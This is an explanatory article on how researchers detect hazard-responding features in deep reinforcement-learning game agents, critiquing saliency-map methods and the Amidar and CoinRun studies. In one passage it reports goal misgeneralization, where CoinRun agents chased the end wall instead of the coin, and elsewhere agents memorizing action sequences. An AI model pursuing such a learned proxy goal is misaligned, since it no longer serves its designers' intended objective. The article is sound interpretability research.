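# Hazard-detecting features in deep reinforcement-learning policies

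## What it means for a game-playing agent to detect a hazard

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to act in an environment by making actions that led to more reward more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network. Video games have been a standard environment for training these agents since the 2010s because they take little compute to run and are scored automatically. Most of these games contain things that kill the player, and trained agents become good at avoiding them. Researchers have looked inside the networks and reported hazard features, which are parts of the network that respond to enemies, saws and pits.

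A hazard here is anything in the environment that ends the episode (one play-through) or takes away a life on contact. Avoidance behaviour is any action that lowers the chance of contact, regardless of what in the network produces it. An agent can therefore avoid hazards without detecting any. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Atari games as research environments, warns that these games are entirely deterministic, so an agent could do very well by memorizing one sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018) describes similar behaviour in a Ms. Pac-Man agent, which sometimes repeats action sequences from training when it is in positions outside its training experience.

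CoinRun, the main game in this subject, makes memorizing harder. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a platform game in which a generator builds each level from a random seed, so researchers can test an agent on levels it has never seen. An agent trained on 100 levels completed 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. With an unlimited supply of training levels, the same kind of network completed 98% of new levels. The second agent had to learn something about saws in general, whereas the first could get past the saws in its training levels without doing so.

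An agent can also succeed by chance. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) tested a policy that picks its actions at random on an easy setting of a later version of CoinRun. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and the policy scored 3.28 on average, so it reached the coin in about a third of levels without detecting anything.

### From image to action

A CoinRun agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image centred on its character, with three colour values per pixel. A convolutional network processes this image in layers. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values by a filter's weights, adds up the products and typically sets negative sums to zero. Each filter produces a new grid of numbers, called a channel, with large values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer's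 filters run over these channels, so they can respond to arrangements of simple patterns, such as a grey disc with a jagged rim. After several such layers, the network feeds the resulting grids into layers with no spatial layout, which compute the outputs.

A unit is one neuron or one channel. A direction is a weighted combination of units, such as 0.8 times one channel plus 0.6 times another, which researchers treat as one candidate feature. Directions matter because training doesn't force a network to represent each kind of object in its own channel. A saw might show up only in the joint activity of several channels, each of which also responds to other things. Researchers can look for such combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large set. They have mostly used this method on language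 models. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) applied it to a game-style agent trained on a simple task and found a number of directions that people could interpret.

What comes out at the end depends on the training method. An actor-critic agent has two kinds of output. The actor gives one number per action, which the network converts into probabilities, and the agent draws its next action from them. This mapping from an observation to probabilities over actions is the policy. The critic gives a single number, the value function, which estimates the discounted reward still to come from the current state s:

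V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at the coming steps, E is the average over the ways the game may go, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training raises an action's probability if it turns out better than the critic predicted and lowers it if it turns out worse. PPO and A2C, the algorithms used to train most of the agents in this literature, both work this way.

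The actor and critic commonly share every layer except the last, so a hazard feature in the shared layers can feed both outputs or only one. After training, the agent acts from the policy alone, so deleting the critic's output would not change how it plays.

A deep Q-network (DQN) has no separate actor. For each action a in state s, it estimates Q(s, a), the discounted future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate, and Keshari points out that this "greedy" choice is the trained policy. An actor-critic agent's trained policy is instead a set of probabilities over actions. Keshari's lightly trained CoinRun agents scored 5.72 on new levels when they sampled actions from these probabilities and 3.57 when they always took the most probable action. A claim that a unit "changes the action" of an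 actor-critic agent is therefore best read as a claim about probabilities.

### What the games reward

In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of the game, which is part of Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games. The obstacles between the start and the coin are stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, chasms that lead to death (with lava at the bottom in the original game), and harmless crates. Touching a saw or an enemy kills the character at once.

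The original CoinRun painted two small squares in the corner of each image to show the character's horizontal and vertical speed, since the danger from a saw depends on how fast the character is moving towards it. The Procgen version leaves the squares out, which its designers say makes the game significantly harder. The best-known study of a CoinRun agent's internals, from 2020, used the original version, so its findings may not apply to agents that lack the speed display.

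The coin is the only source of reward, and it pays a fixed amount. Death carries no penalty. A level ends when the character dies, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps, and in the first and last of these cases the agent gets the same nothing. So a hazard matters to training only because death ends the chance of the coin. This also gives the value function an unusually plain meaning. If the coin counts as 1, and the agent will reach it with probability p after T more steps, the value is

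V(s) = p × γᵀ

or, where T varies, the average of γᵀ over the plays that succeed, multiplied by p. It is a time-discounted probability of finishing the level. Cobbe and colleagues set γ at 0.999 in 2018, because a very good agent needs between 50 and 500 steps per level. At that setting a certain coin 50 steps away is worth 0.95 and one 500 steps away is worth 0.61.

Danger and delay therefore both reduce the value by a multiplier. A one-in-ten risk of death multiplies it by 0.9, and so does a detour of about 105 steps. An agent that maximized this value perfectly would accept a 10% risk of dying to avoid any longer detour. Whether the network detects the hazard is a separate question from whether avoidance under such a reward counts as self-protection, meaning a mechanism that works to keep the agent itself in operation.

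Rewards differ in other games. In FruitBot, another Procgen game, the player gets a positive reward for collecting fruit and a larger negative reward for collecting anything else, so training directly penalizes collecting the bad objects. In the Atari games, the reward follows each game's score, so the value function is a discounted sum of points instead of a probability.

Two Atari games, Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man, come up repeatedly. In Amidar, the player must cover every passage of a grid while avoiding enemies. At one point, according to the Farama Foundation's *Amidar* page, the enemies turn into chickens that the player can catch. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while four ghosts chase her, and she loses a life if one catches her. *Decision Making Agent Searching for Markov Models in Near-Deterministic World* (2011) explains that after she eats a power dot, the ghosts turn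 blue for a short period and she can eat them for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points in turn.

A ghost is therefore a hazard at some times and a source of reward at others. A unit that responds to ghosts of either colour detects ghosts, so the network must get information about the danger from somewhere else. BigFish, also in Procgen, is a harder case. Other fish kill the player only if they are wider than the player's own fish, so a hazardous fish becomes food once the player outgrows it, even though its appearance hasn't changed. Saws in CoinRun are always hazards, which makes the game a convenient place to look for hazard features but may also make the results look better than they would in other games.

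### Six claims in one phrase

"The agent has a saw detector" can mean several things. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, took a first step towards separating them. They proposed that researchers write any explanation based on a heat map of the image in three parts: which objects the map highlights, what the network has learned to represent, and what behaviour results. For hazards it pays to cut more finely. Take an imaginary channel 12 in a CoinRun agent. From weakest to strongest, the claims are:

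1. **A region of the image matters.** "Changing the pixels around the saw changes the network's output."
2. **A unit responds to the hazard.** "Channel 12 is active where there is a saw and quiet where there is none."
3. **The unit lowers predicted value.** "Activity in channel 12 makes the critic's estimate of finishing the level go down."
4. **The unit changes the action.** "Turning channel 12 up makes the agent more likely to jump."
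5. **Avoidance depends on the unit.** "Without channel 12, the agent dies on saws that it used to clear."
6. **The whole path is known.** "These filters pick out the saw's rim, channel 12 combines them, and these connections carry the result to the jump output."

The claims are ordered by how much evidence they usually need, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, a channel that feeds the actor and bypasses the critic could be vital to avoidance without lowering predicted value. Inferring a stronger claim from a weaker one is even less reliable, and can fail at each step.

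If blurring a saw at the edge of a platform changes the network's output, a unit that responds to edges may account for the whole effect, because the blur also smears the platform's edge. Atrey and colleagues raise a deeper worry, which is that the game could never draw a blurred patch, so the network's response to one may be poor evidence of how it responds to real scenes. When they moved highlighted enemies in Amidar nearer to the player and farther away, the highlighting barely changed, which suggests that it did not mark a detector of nearby enemies. Using described features of the game instead of pixels does not identify such detectors either. *ReShap* (2026) compares DQN, PPO and A2C agents in Ms. Pac-Man by dividing each policy's decisions among 16 features of the game state, which shows which inputs matter but not which units, if any, respond to a ghost.

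A channel can also respond reliably to saws without affecting predicted value. After the character jumps over a saw, the saw is still on the screen and channel 12 is still active there, but the saw no longer affects the chance of reaching the coin, so it should not affect a well-trained critic's output. Even the coin, the most important object in the game, may not affect a critic's output. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained CoinRun agents on levels where the coin always lay beside the end wall, then compared the critic's output on images with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage of the level, and predicted value rose at the end of the level in both cases.

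The clearest case of an actor not following its critic comes from the same agents. The critic gave its highest values to states in which the character touched the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then built levels in which the character could pass through that wall. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or turned back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through, away from the states that the critic rated highest. The experiment concerns a goal, but the same thing could happen with a hazard. A channel could lower the critic's estimate at every saw while other parts of the network made the actor jump.

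If the character is already falling onto an enemy and no button can save it, a good critic's value estimate drops sharply, but the action probabilities need not change. Similarly, in a DQN, a unit that lowers every action's Q-value by 0.3 lowers the predicted value by 0.3 without changing which action the agent chooses.

Even if turning channel 12 up makes the agent jump, the agent may not need that channel to avoid saws. A second channel might respond to the same saws and also feed the jump output, so the agent could still jump without channel 12. Or the saw might stand just before a step that the character has to jump anyway. In both cases, a researcher who only turns the channel up will find a strong effect on the action but won't learn what happens when the channel is absent. The researcher may also be forcing the channel to a level of activity that never occurs in play.

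Deleting a channel and counting deaths can show whether the agent relies on the channel to survive, but not how the channel helps. A convolutional channel applies the same filter across the whole image, and in the original CoinRun the top left corner always contains the speed display. A channel that responds to saws in the middle of the image might therefore also respond to the speed squares in the corner. Deleting it could make the agent mistime its jumps and die on saws more often, even if losing the saw response had no effect. This explanation would be less likely if deaths rose at saws but not at enemies or chasms. Ruling it out would require tracing which inputs drive the channel, which later units take input from it, and how their activity affects the jump output.

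## Saliency maps of enemies, and whether they explain avoidance

Researchers usually use a saliency map as evidence that a region of the image matters. This heat map shows how strongly each part of the image affects an output of the network. Many researchers have seen an enemy highlighted on the map and the agent moving away from it, and concluded that the agent avoids enemies because it detects them. Few of them tested that conclusion, and the best-known test did not support it.

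### Four ways to compute saliency

The earliest of the four methods takes a derivative. For an output f of the network, such as the Q-value of one action, the saliency of pixel i in image x is the size of

∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

which is how fast the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. The derivatives for all pixels and outputs form a matrix called the Jacobian, so researchers call the result Jacobian saliency. Wang and colleagues applied it to deep reinforcement learning in 2016, using a network that computed the value of the state and the relative merit of each action in two separate streams. In the driving game Enduro, as Atrey and colleagues quote them, the value stream had learned to attend to the road, while the action stream attended only when there were cars immediately in front, "so as to avoid collisions". The heat map supports the first part of that sentence. The purpose at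 the end is an interpretation.

Jacobian maps are cheap to compute, but a derivative describes a tiny change to single pixels, and an enemy is a group of many pixels. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, objected that changing an image along its gradient tends to produce something unlike any real game image. They also found the resulting maps poor in practice. Their alternative was to smudge one small area at a time and measure how much the output changes. The smudged frame is

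Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M(i, j)

Here Iₜ is the frame at time t, A(Iₜ) is the same frame after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. M(i, j) is a mask that is strongest at the point (i, j) and fades out around it, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The saliency of that point for the actor is then

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖πᵤ(I₁:ₜ) − πᵤ(I′₁:ₜ)‖²

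where πᵤ stands for the actor's raw outputs before the network converts them into probabilities, I₁:ₜ is the sequence of frames so far, and I′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with the smudge in its last frame. Putting the value function V in place of πᵤ gives a separate map for the critic. Greydanus and colleagues did this at every fifth pixel of an 80 by 80 image, which makes 256 smudges per frame.

The formula squares the change in output, which removes its sign. If smudging a ghost raises the critic's estimate and smudging a fruit lowers it by the same amount, both objects are equally bright, so the map doesn't show which is the danger and which is the reward. The formula also uses the policy's raw outputs instead of its action probabilities. Adding the same number to every raw output doesn't change the probabilities, but the formula still returns a positive saliency (3, for six actions and a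 shift of 1). Greydanus and colleagues used the raw outputs because the maps looked sharper.

The smudge also affects only the latest frame, and these agents had a recurrent memory of earlier ones. An enemy could therefore be faint on the map while the network still uses its remembered position. Something similar may have happened in Pong, where the map for a strong agent highlighted the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, "not even the ball". Greydanus and colleagues reasoned that the ball moves deterministically and so needs little attention in any one frame. If that is right, an agent may use an object even when its saliency is low.

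Greydanus and colleagues examined agents in six Atari games. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an enemy as a target, the alien that the agent was about to shoot. The actor's and critic's maps both covered the area above the ship. They thought the agent might be checking this area for enemy fire. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents failed to avoid ghosts, and their maps followed the corridors but not the ghosts. In Enduro, a weak agent's map highlighted distant mountains instead of the car that the agent should have been tracking.

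Greydanus and colleagues noticed that the agent gets zero reward when a ghost catches it, and suggested that the reward was too sparse for the agent to learn that capture is bad. That can't be the whole explanation, because dying in CoinRun also gives zero reward and well-trained CoinRun agents still learn to get past saws. The agent may lose less future reward by dying in Ms. Pac-Man, where the player has spare lives.

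The same paper contains one good check on the method. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that revealed an expert agent's most likely action, then trained new agents to predict that action. Agents trained with real hints and agents trained with random ones played so similarly that the researchers could not tell them apart by watching, but the saliency maps showed the difference in all three games tried. So blurring can find a region known to matter. The check does not cover enemies, because nobody knew in advance how much the agents relied on them.

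A third method removes whole objects. Iyer and colleagues introduced it in 2018. It finds each object by template matching, which means searching the image for a stored picture of the object, then masks the object and measures the change in the Q-values:

Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

If researchers keep its sign, this difference can show whether an object raises or lowers an action's estimated value, which the squared blur score can't. Atrey and colleagues describe the method as filling the removed object's pixels with the background colour, whereas *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a constant grey. The choice matters because painting over an enemy with the background colour leaves a scene the game might really draw, and a grey block usually doesn't.

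Object-based methods also depend on finding the right objects. In 2018, Goel and colleagues trained a network to pick out objects in the game Beam Rider. It learned to segment the decorative light beams but missed the much smaller enemies.

### Attention built into the agent

The fourth method needs no smudging or masking, because the agent produces the map while it plays. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built a network that first turns the image into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell c has a key kc, which describes its content and position, and a value vector vc, which holds the information to pass on. (This "value" has nothing to do with the value function.) A recurrent part of the network produces four queries at each step. For a query q, the weight of cell c is

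Ac = exp(q · kc) / Σ exp(q · kd), summed over all cells d

and the network passes on only the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σ Ac vc. A cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the decision, and the weights themselves serve as the saliency map.

Across the Atari games, the attention weights were usually high on the player, enemies, power-ups and the score. Mott and colleagues also described what looks like hazard avoidance. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, attention ran along the paths in front of the player, and when it reached a ghost, the agent took a different path. In Space Invaders, a spot of attention followed the ship on each side. The researchers called these spots "trip-wires" because the agent moved away as soon as a bullet crossed one.

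These descriptions come from example frames and videos, and Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may not give a full explanation. An attention weight shows where information came from but not what the information was. The layers below the attention mix each cell with its neighbours and with earlier frames, so a cell next to a ghost may carry information about the ghost. Zuo and colleagues also point out that the attention has to be trained together with the agent, so it can't explain an agent already trained without it.

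Mott and colleagues also applied the blurring method to their own attention agent and to an ordinary one in Ms. Pac-Man. The actors' maps were broadly similar, with most of the saliency close to Pac-Man, but the critics' maps differed completely. The ordinary critic was mostly sensitive to the displayed score, and the attention agent's critic to the paths ahead. A finding that one network's critic is sensitive to ghosts may therefore be weak evidence about another network that plays the same game.

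Mott and colleagues ran one experiment on an enemy in Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine and shoots at fish. They inserted a fish into the image at a time and place where none ever appeared in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish was only in the image, not in the game itself, so the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again.

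This is decent evidence that the agent detects fish, because an agent replaying a memorized sequence would have ignored the inserted fish. But the agent approached the fish and attacked it, so this isn't evidence of avoidance. It is also a single illustrated case, with no report of how often the agent reacted or how it responded to a harmless object inserted the same way.

### From a heat map to a testable hypothesis

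To find out how often researchers did experiments of this kind, Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited one of the four methods. They found 11 that used saliency maps to make claims about an agent's behaviour, 46 claims in all. The researchers making these claims always took the highlighted area to be the agent's focus. In 40 claims they also proposed an explanation of the behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence, and none of those three was based on Jacobian maps, which accounted for 21 of the claims.

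About a dozen of the 46 claims concern ghosts, cars, bullets or other things that the player must avoid. None of the three experiments tested whether an agent had detected one of these. One added an extra pellet to Ms. Pac-Man to check for memorized routes, and another inverted a formation of ships in Space Invaders to check for a fixed shooting strategy. The third confirmed over several plays that a Seaquest agent mostly died by running out of oxygen rather than by hitting enemies. The survey's count is arguably a little too strict, because it treats all of Mott and colleagues' claims as untested even though they ran an experiment with an inserted fish. Counting that experiment would raise the total to four.

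Some of the claims could not be tested as written. One said that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not "misunderstood" the diver. Their three-part form (highlighted objects, learned representation, resulting behaviour) is meant to prevent untestable claims like this one.

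For Amidar, an explanation of this form is that enemies are salient, so the agent has learned to identify enemies close to it, which lets it avoid collisions successfully. If the highlighting reflects a representation of nearby enemies, moving an enemy closer to the agent should make that enemy brighter on the map.

Moving the enemy properly requires control of the game, not only the image. Atrey and colleagues call a blur or a grey patch a distortion, because it changes the pixels without changing the game state. Other interventions change the game state but preserve the concept under study, such as reflecting a symmetrical scene. "Fat-hand" interventions unintentionally change other relevant things too. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. The game then draws the altered scene as usual, so the network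 receives an image of a state the game can represent.

An experiment in Breakout cast doubt on one interpretation of a saliency map. Players of the game try to dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. When an agent had nearly finished a tunnel, the map highlighted that area, which suggested that the agent was aiming at it. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways, including the tunnel. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right, so the highlighting depended at least partly on screen position.

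### What kept the Amidar agent alive

The next two tests used an A2C agent trained on Amidar. On its saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent might have learned a kind of lookup table. Because the game is deterministic, the agent could use the score to track its place in a fixed sequence of moves.

They changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number at similar intervals, fixing it for the whole game, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They ran 50 samples of up to 1,000 steps. All four changes altered the total reward over time, typically because the agent died early, and the resets and random numbers noticeably hurt performance. But the saliency of the score followed almost the same pattern as in normal play.

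With object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations were insignificant, but in their detailed results three have p-values below 0.001, and only the one for the fixed score is insignificant (p = 0.20). Their main point still holds, since even the largest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

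The early deaths are the most interesting result about hazards. The agent became worse at staying alive when the displayed score was wrong, even though the experiment hadn't altered the enemies, so part of its avoidance behaviour must have depended on the score. This is more consistent with an agent that had memorized where to be at each score than with one that simply watches for enemies and dodges them. The result isn't conclusive, because an unfamiliar score could also disturb the network's processing of everything else on the screen.

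### Moving the enemies in Amidar

For the enemy test, Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of one episode without changing anything. In each frame they measured the Manhattan distance (horizontal plus vertical) from the player to each of the five enemies, along with each enemy's saliency, averaged over a 7 by 7 pixel box. They then took the enemies that were salient at each step, moved them closer and farther away, and measured again. If nearer enemies are more salient, the slope and the correlation r should both be negative. These are the results with object masking:

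| Enemy | Slope, as played | r, as played | p, as played | Slope, enemy moved | r, enemy moved | p, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 | −0.036 | 0.26 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −0.001 | −0.298 | 0.35 | 0.013 | 0.039 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.119 | 0.00016 | −0.008 | −0.022 | 0.79 |
| 4 | −0.008 | −0.275 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | −0.011 | −0.028 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.13 | −0.033 | −0.063 | 0.47 |

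The correlation and p-value for enemy 2 as played can't both be right. With 1,000 frames, a correlation of −0.298 would have a p-value of roughly 10⁻²¹, not 0.35. The likely cause is a misplaced decimal point, because the other four rows are consistent with 1,000 frames and this one would be too if r were −0.0298.

With that correction, two of the five correlations in normal play are significant, but in opposite directions. Enemy 4 was more salient when it was near, and enemy 3 when it was far away. Distance accounts for about 8% of the variation in saliency for enemy 4 and about 1% for enemy 3. Even these p-values are too low, because an enemy hardly moves from one frame to the next, so 1,000 consecutive frames contain much less information than 1,000 independent observations. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, no correlation was significant.

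Atrey and colleagues also report no correlation with the other two methods, but their own numbers don't quite support this. With blurring, all five correlations in normal play were negative, between −0.191 and −0.320, with all p-values below 10⁻⁸, so nearer enemies tended to be more salient on these maps. The method may account for some of this, because blurring an enemy right beside the player also blurs the player, who is almost always salient.

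Moving the enemies removed most of this trend. Enemy 1 still had a correlation of −0.126 (p = 0.01), but the other four had no significant correlation. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low in five tests about 5% of the time. In the table for blurring, the slope and correlation also have opposite signs for enemies 4 and 5, which is impossible in a simple regression, so the exact values may be unreliable.

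With Jacobian maps, four of the five correlations in normal play were statistically significant but tiny, and the largest was −0.145. For the moved enemies, every entry in the table is zero, including the p-values. A correlation of zero has a p-value of 1, so these entries look like a failed calculation or missing data and shouldn't count as a measured null result.

The test with moved enemies was also smaller than the one in normal play. The printed values of r and p imply about 110 to 150 measurements for each of enemies 2 to 5. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.16 to 0.19 to be significant. The test would probably have detected a relationship as strong as enemy 4's in normal play, but it could easily have missed one half as strong.

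### What the null result rules out

The result is fairly good evidence against the specific idea that nearer enemies are more salient, at least for object masking. Atrey and colleagues got the idea from watching episodes, where close enemies seemed brighter in the saliency maps, but their measurements did not support it. People who watch a game already know that close enemies are dangerous, so they can easily see this pattern in a flickering heat map.

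But this doesn't mean the agent ignored enemies. Enemies were salient at various times, so masking them did change the network's output. An agent could respond equally strongly to enemies at every distance. It could also respond only to enemies within a few steps, in which case a straight line fitted across all distances would be nearly flat. Manhattan distance is also a poor measure of danger in a maze. An enemy one passage away may be close in pixels but have no quick way to reach the player, while a distant one may be heading straight down the player's route.

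The experiment also doesn't test the last part of its hypothesis. Atrey and colleagues measured how the saliency changed when they moved an enemy, but not whether the agent's action changed or whether it collided more often. If the saliency had stayed flat while the agent turned away every time an enemy came close, saliency would have been a bad guide to avoidance, even though the agent detected enemies very well. A more direct test would compare the agent's action probabilities when an enemy is in the passage the player is about to enter with those when it is at the same distance in a passage that leads nowhere near the player.

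Finally, the experiment tested one A2C agent in one game. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model arbitrary and say that their emphasis is on the methods of explanation. This agent was also an awkward choice for studying hazard detection, because its survival depended so much on the displayed score. The experiment would be worth repeating on an agent trained on randomly generated levels. No fixed sequence of moves works there, so training would more strongly favor responding to the enemies on the screen.

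They recommend treating saliency maps as a way to find hypotheses, not as explanations. This seems right regardless of the exact numbers for Amidar. A map shows that the output is sensitive to one kind of change in a region. The claim that detecting an enemy causes the agent to avoid it is about how the agent would respond to other changes, such as moving the enemy.

### Later methods

One reply is that the older methods measured the wrong output. The blur score adds up the changes to all the actions, so an enemy can look important because hiding it affects actions the agent was never going to take. In 2020, Puri and colleagues published SARFA, a method that tries to isolate what is relevant to the chosen action. Zuo and colleagues say it improves on blurring by removing a change's effect on the other, irrelevant actions.

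Zuo and colleagues compared SARFA with blurring on agents in six environments, including Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Super Mario Bros. One of their measures removes pixels from most to least salient and averages the probability of the agent's original action. A low average means that the map highlighted pixels the action depended on. SARFA scored better than blurring in all six environments, but the difference was large only in Ms. Pac-Man (18.8% against 39.1%) and Seaquest (7.6% against 14.4%). In Super Mario Bros, both methods did poorly, at 55.6% and 56.4%.

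Their own method, VisionMask, trains a second network to draw the map. For each action, this network outputs a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and a combined image keeps the pixels with high numbers and replaces the rest with background. The agent itself stays fixed. Training pushes the masks to meet several conditions at once:

- The agent should choose its original action when it sees only the pixels in that action's mask.
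- Masks for other actions should not lead it to that action.
- The pixels outside a mask should leave the agent with no preference between actions.
- The mask should stay small.

With the VisionMask image, the Ms. Pac-Man agent chose its original action 98.7% of the time, compared with 46.1% for blurring and 42.4% for SARFA. This comparison favors VisionMask because it was trained to preserve the action and the other two methods weren't designed to. On the pixel-removal measure, VisionMask was only slightly better than SARFA in Ms. Pac-Man, at 17.0%. Any mask trained this way may also be misleading, because the agent doesn't see masked images in play. The second network could learn to exploit quirks in how the agent responds to strange images instead of finding what the agent uses in normal ones.

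Zuo and colleagues also give three examples involving hazards and obstacles. In Super Mario Bros, the agent moved left in front of a piranha plant, and the mask highlighted the plant. When they removed that region, the agent jumped right instead. In Enduro, removing the car in front made the agent accelerate, and in Seaquest, removing a shark behind the submarine made it stop firing. These examples are stronger evidence than a heat map alone because they show the action changing when the hazard disappears. However, they are hand-picked, and the study gives no figures for how often removal changed the action or for the effect of removing a harmless region of the same size. The study also asked 63 people about the maps, and over 89% found them helpful for understanding the agent, but this only measures whether the maps are convincing.

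Other methods use Shapley values, a concept from game theory. To find the contribution of one input, researchers add it to every possible combination of the other inputs and take a weighted average of the change it makes. If either of two ghosts is enough to make the agent turn back, Shapley values give each ghost a share of the credit. Smudging one region at a time would make both look unimportant, because hiding only one ghost changes nothing. Beechey and colleagues showed in 2023 how to apply Shapley values to policies and value functions, though Zuo and colleagues object that this approach assumes knowledge of how the environment changes from state to state.

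*ReShap*, the 2026 work on Ms. Pac-Man, applies Shapley values to features of the game state, which avoids the problem of unnatural pixels. But the result still depends on what value replaces a feature when it is treated as absent. A ghost always has a position, and replacing it with an average position, or with one from another moment of the game, can create combinations that never occur in play, such as a ghost inside a wall. The Shapley values then also reflect the policy's response to those combinations.

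Editing pixels can work as well as editing the game state for testing a single decision, but not for measuring deaths over a longer stretch of play. If a shark is painted out cleanly, the network receives the same image as if the shark had been deleted from the game. (For an agent with memory, the earlier frames would need the same edit.) Atrey and colleagues accept that researchers can do some of their tests by editing pixels, with more effort. Over a longer stretch, however, a painted object may not behave like a real one. The fish that Mott and colleagues painted into Seaquest couldn't die when the agent shot it, and presumably couldn't have killed the agent either, so researchers can't use such edits to count the deaths a hazard causes.

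Among the saliency studies described here, only Atrey and colleagues moved a hazard within the game. The closest later experiment changed the game but had no hazards. In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) made three versions of Pong: one with a single ball, one with a second ball that earned nothing, and one in which both balls counted. They trained 50 agents on each version, then passed credit backwards through the hidden units to measure how much of each agent's decision they could trace back to each ball. They also tested the agents in 100 situations in which both balls arrived at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to reach both.

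The share of attention on each ball matched the agents' choice of which ball to hit. Unexpectedly, agents from the second version still gave the worthless ball some attention, and in the test they still sometimes went for it. Part of the match comes from comparing three groups with different training, so it doesn't prove that attention predicts the behaviour of individual agents within a group. But this design is much stronger than watching one agent's heat map, and it would be easy to apply to hazards. Researchers could train one set of agents on a game where an enemy kills and another on one where an identical-looking enemy is harmless, then check whether the saliency of the enemy differs between them and whether it predicts which agents keep their distance.

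## Finding the units that respond to enemies and obstacles

A saliency map relates a region of the image to an output without showing the computation in between. To find a hazard feature, researchers have to record the activations of individual units while the agent plays. The most detailed attempt is the 2020 CoinRun study, which found directions in one layer of one agent that respond to saws and enemies. The study began with the standard technique for showing what a unit responds to, which failed almost completely.

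### The agent and its third layer

The researchers trained their agent with PPO for about 2 billion time steps on randomly generated levels, until it failed only about one level in 200. The agent receives one image at a time and has no memory, which makes it easier to study because a unit's activity depends only on the current image.

The network has five convolutional layers. Pooling steps between some of them merge each 2 by 2 block of cells into one, so cells in later layers draw on larger patches of the image. The patch sizes in this table follow from the sizes of the filters and pooling blocks:

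| Layer | Filter size | Channels | Image patch behind each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 7 by 7 | 16 | 7 by 7 pixels |
| 2a | 5 by 5 | 32 | 16 by 16 pixels |
| 2b | 5 by 5 | 32 | 24 by 24 pixels |
| 3a | 5 by 5 | 32 | 42 by 42 pixels |
| 4a | 5 by 5 | 32 | most or all of the image |

The next two layers have 256 and 512 units and no spatial layout. Ten outputs follow: the value function and one number for each of nine actions.

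Most of the features that the researchers could name were in the third convolutional layer, 2b, where each cell covers enough of the image to include a whole object and some of its surroundings. The researchers' deeper explanation is based on what varies in CoinRun. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, so the earlier layers can rely on memorized arrangements of colours. Its rules are also few and fixed, and the later layers seem to hold mixtures of object combinations that are hard to decipher. The positions of objects change from level to level, and the network locates them in layer 2b.

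The researchers also designed the network to be readable. They started from IMPALA, an existing architecture for reinforcement learning, and removed the connections that skip layers. They also cut the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 5, which seemed to help the most. With 12 layers, the object features were spread across several layers and mixed with less readable ones. A standard CoinRun agent may therefore detect saws just as well, even if no single layer makes the detector easy to find.

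### Synthesized images

Gradient-based feature visualization creates an image that excites a chosen unit as much as possible. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes every pixel in the direction that raises the unit's activity:

x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activity and η is a small step size. Researchers usually also shift the image by a few pixels between steps or penalize harsh contrasts, because otherwise the result tends to look like static. In networks that classify photographs, the method often produces recognizable textures and parts of objects. A unit that detects saws should in principle produce something like a saw, so researchers don't have to guess beforehand what the unit detects.

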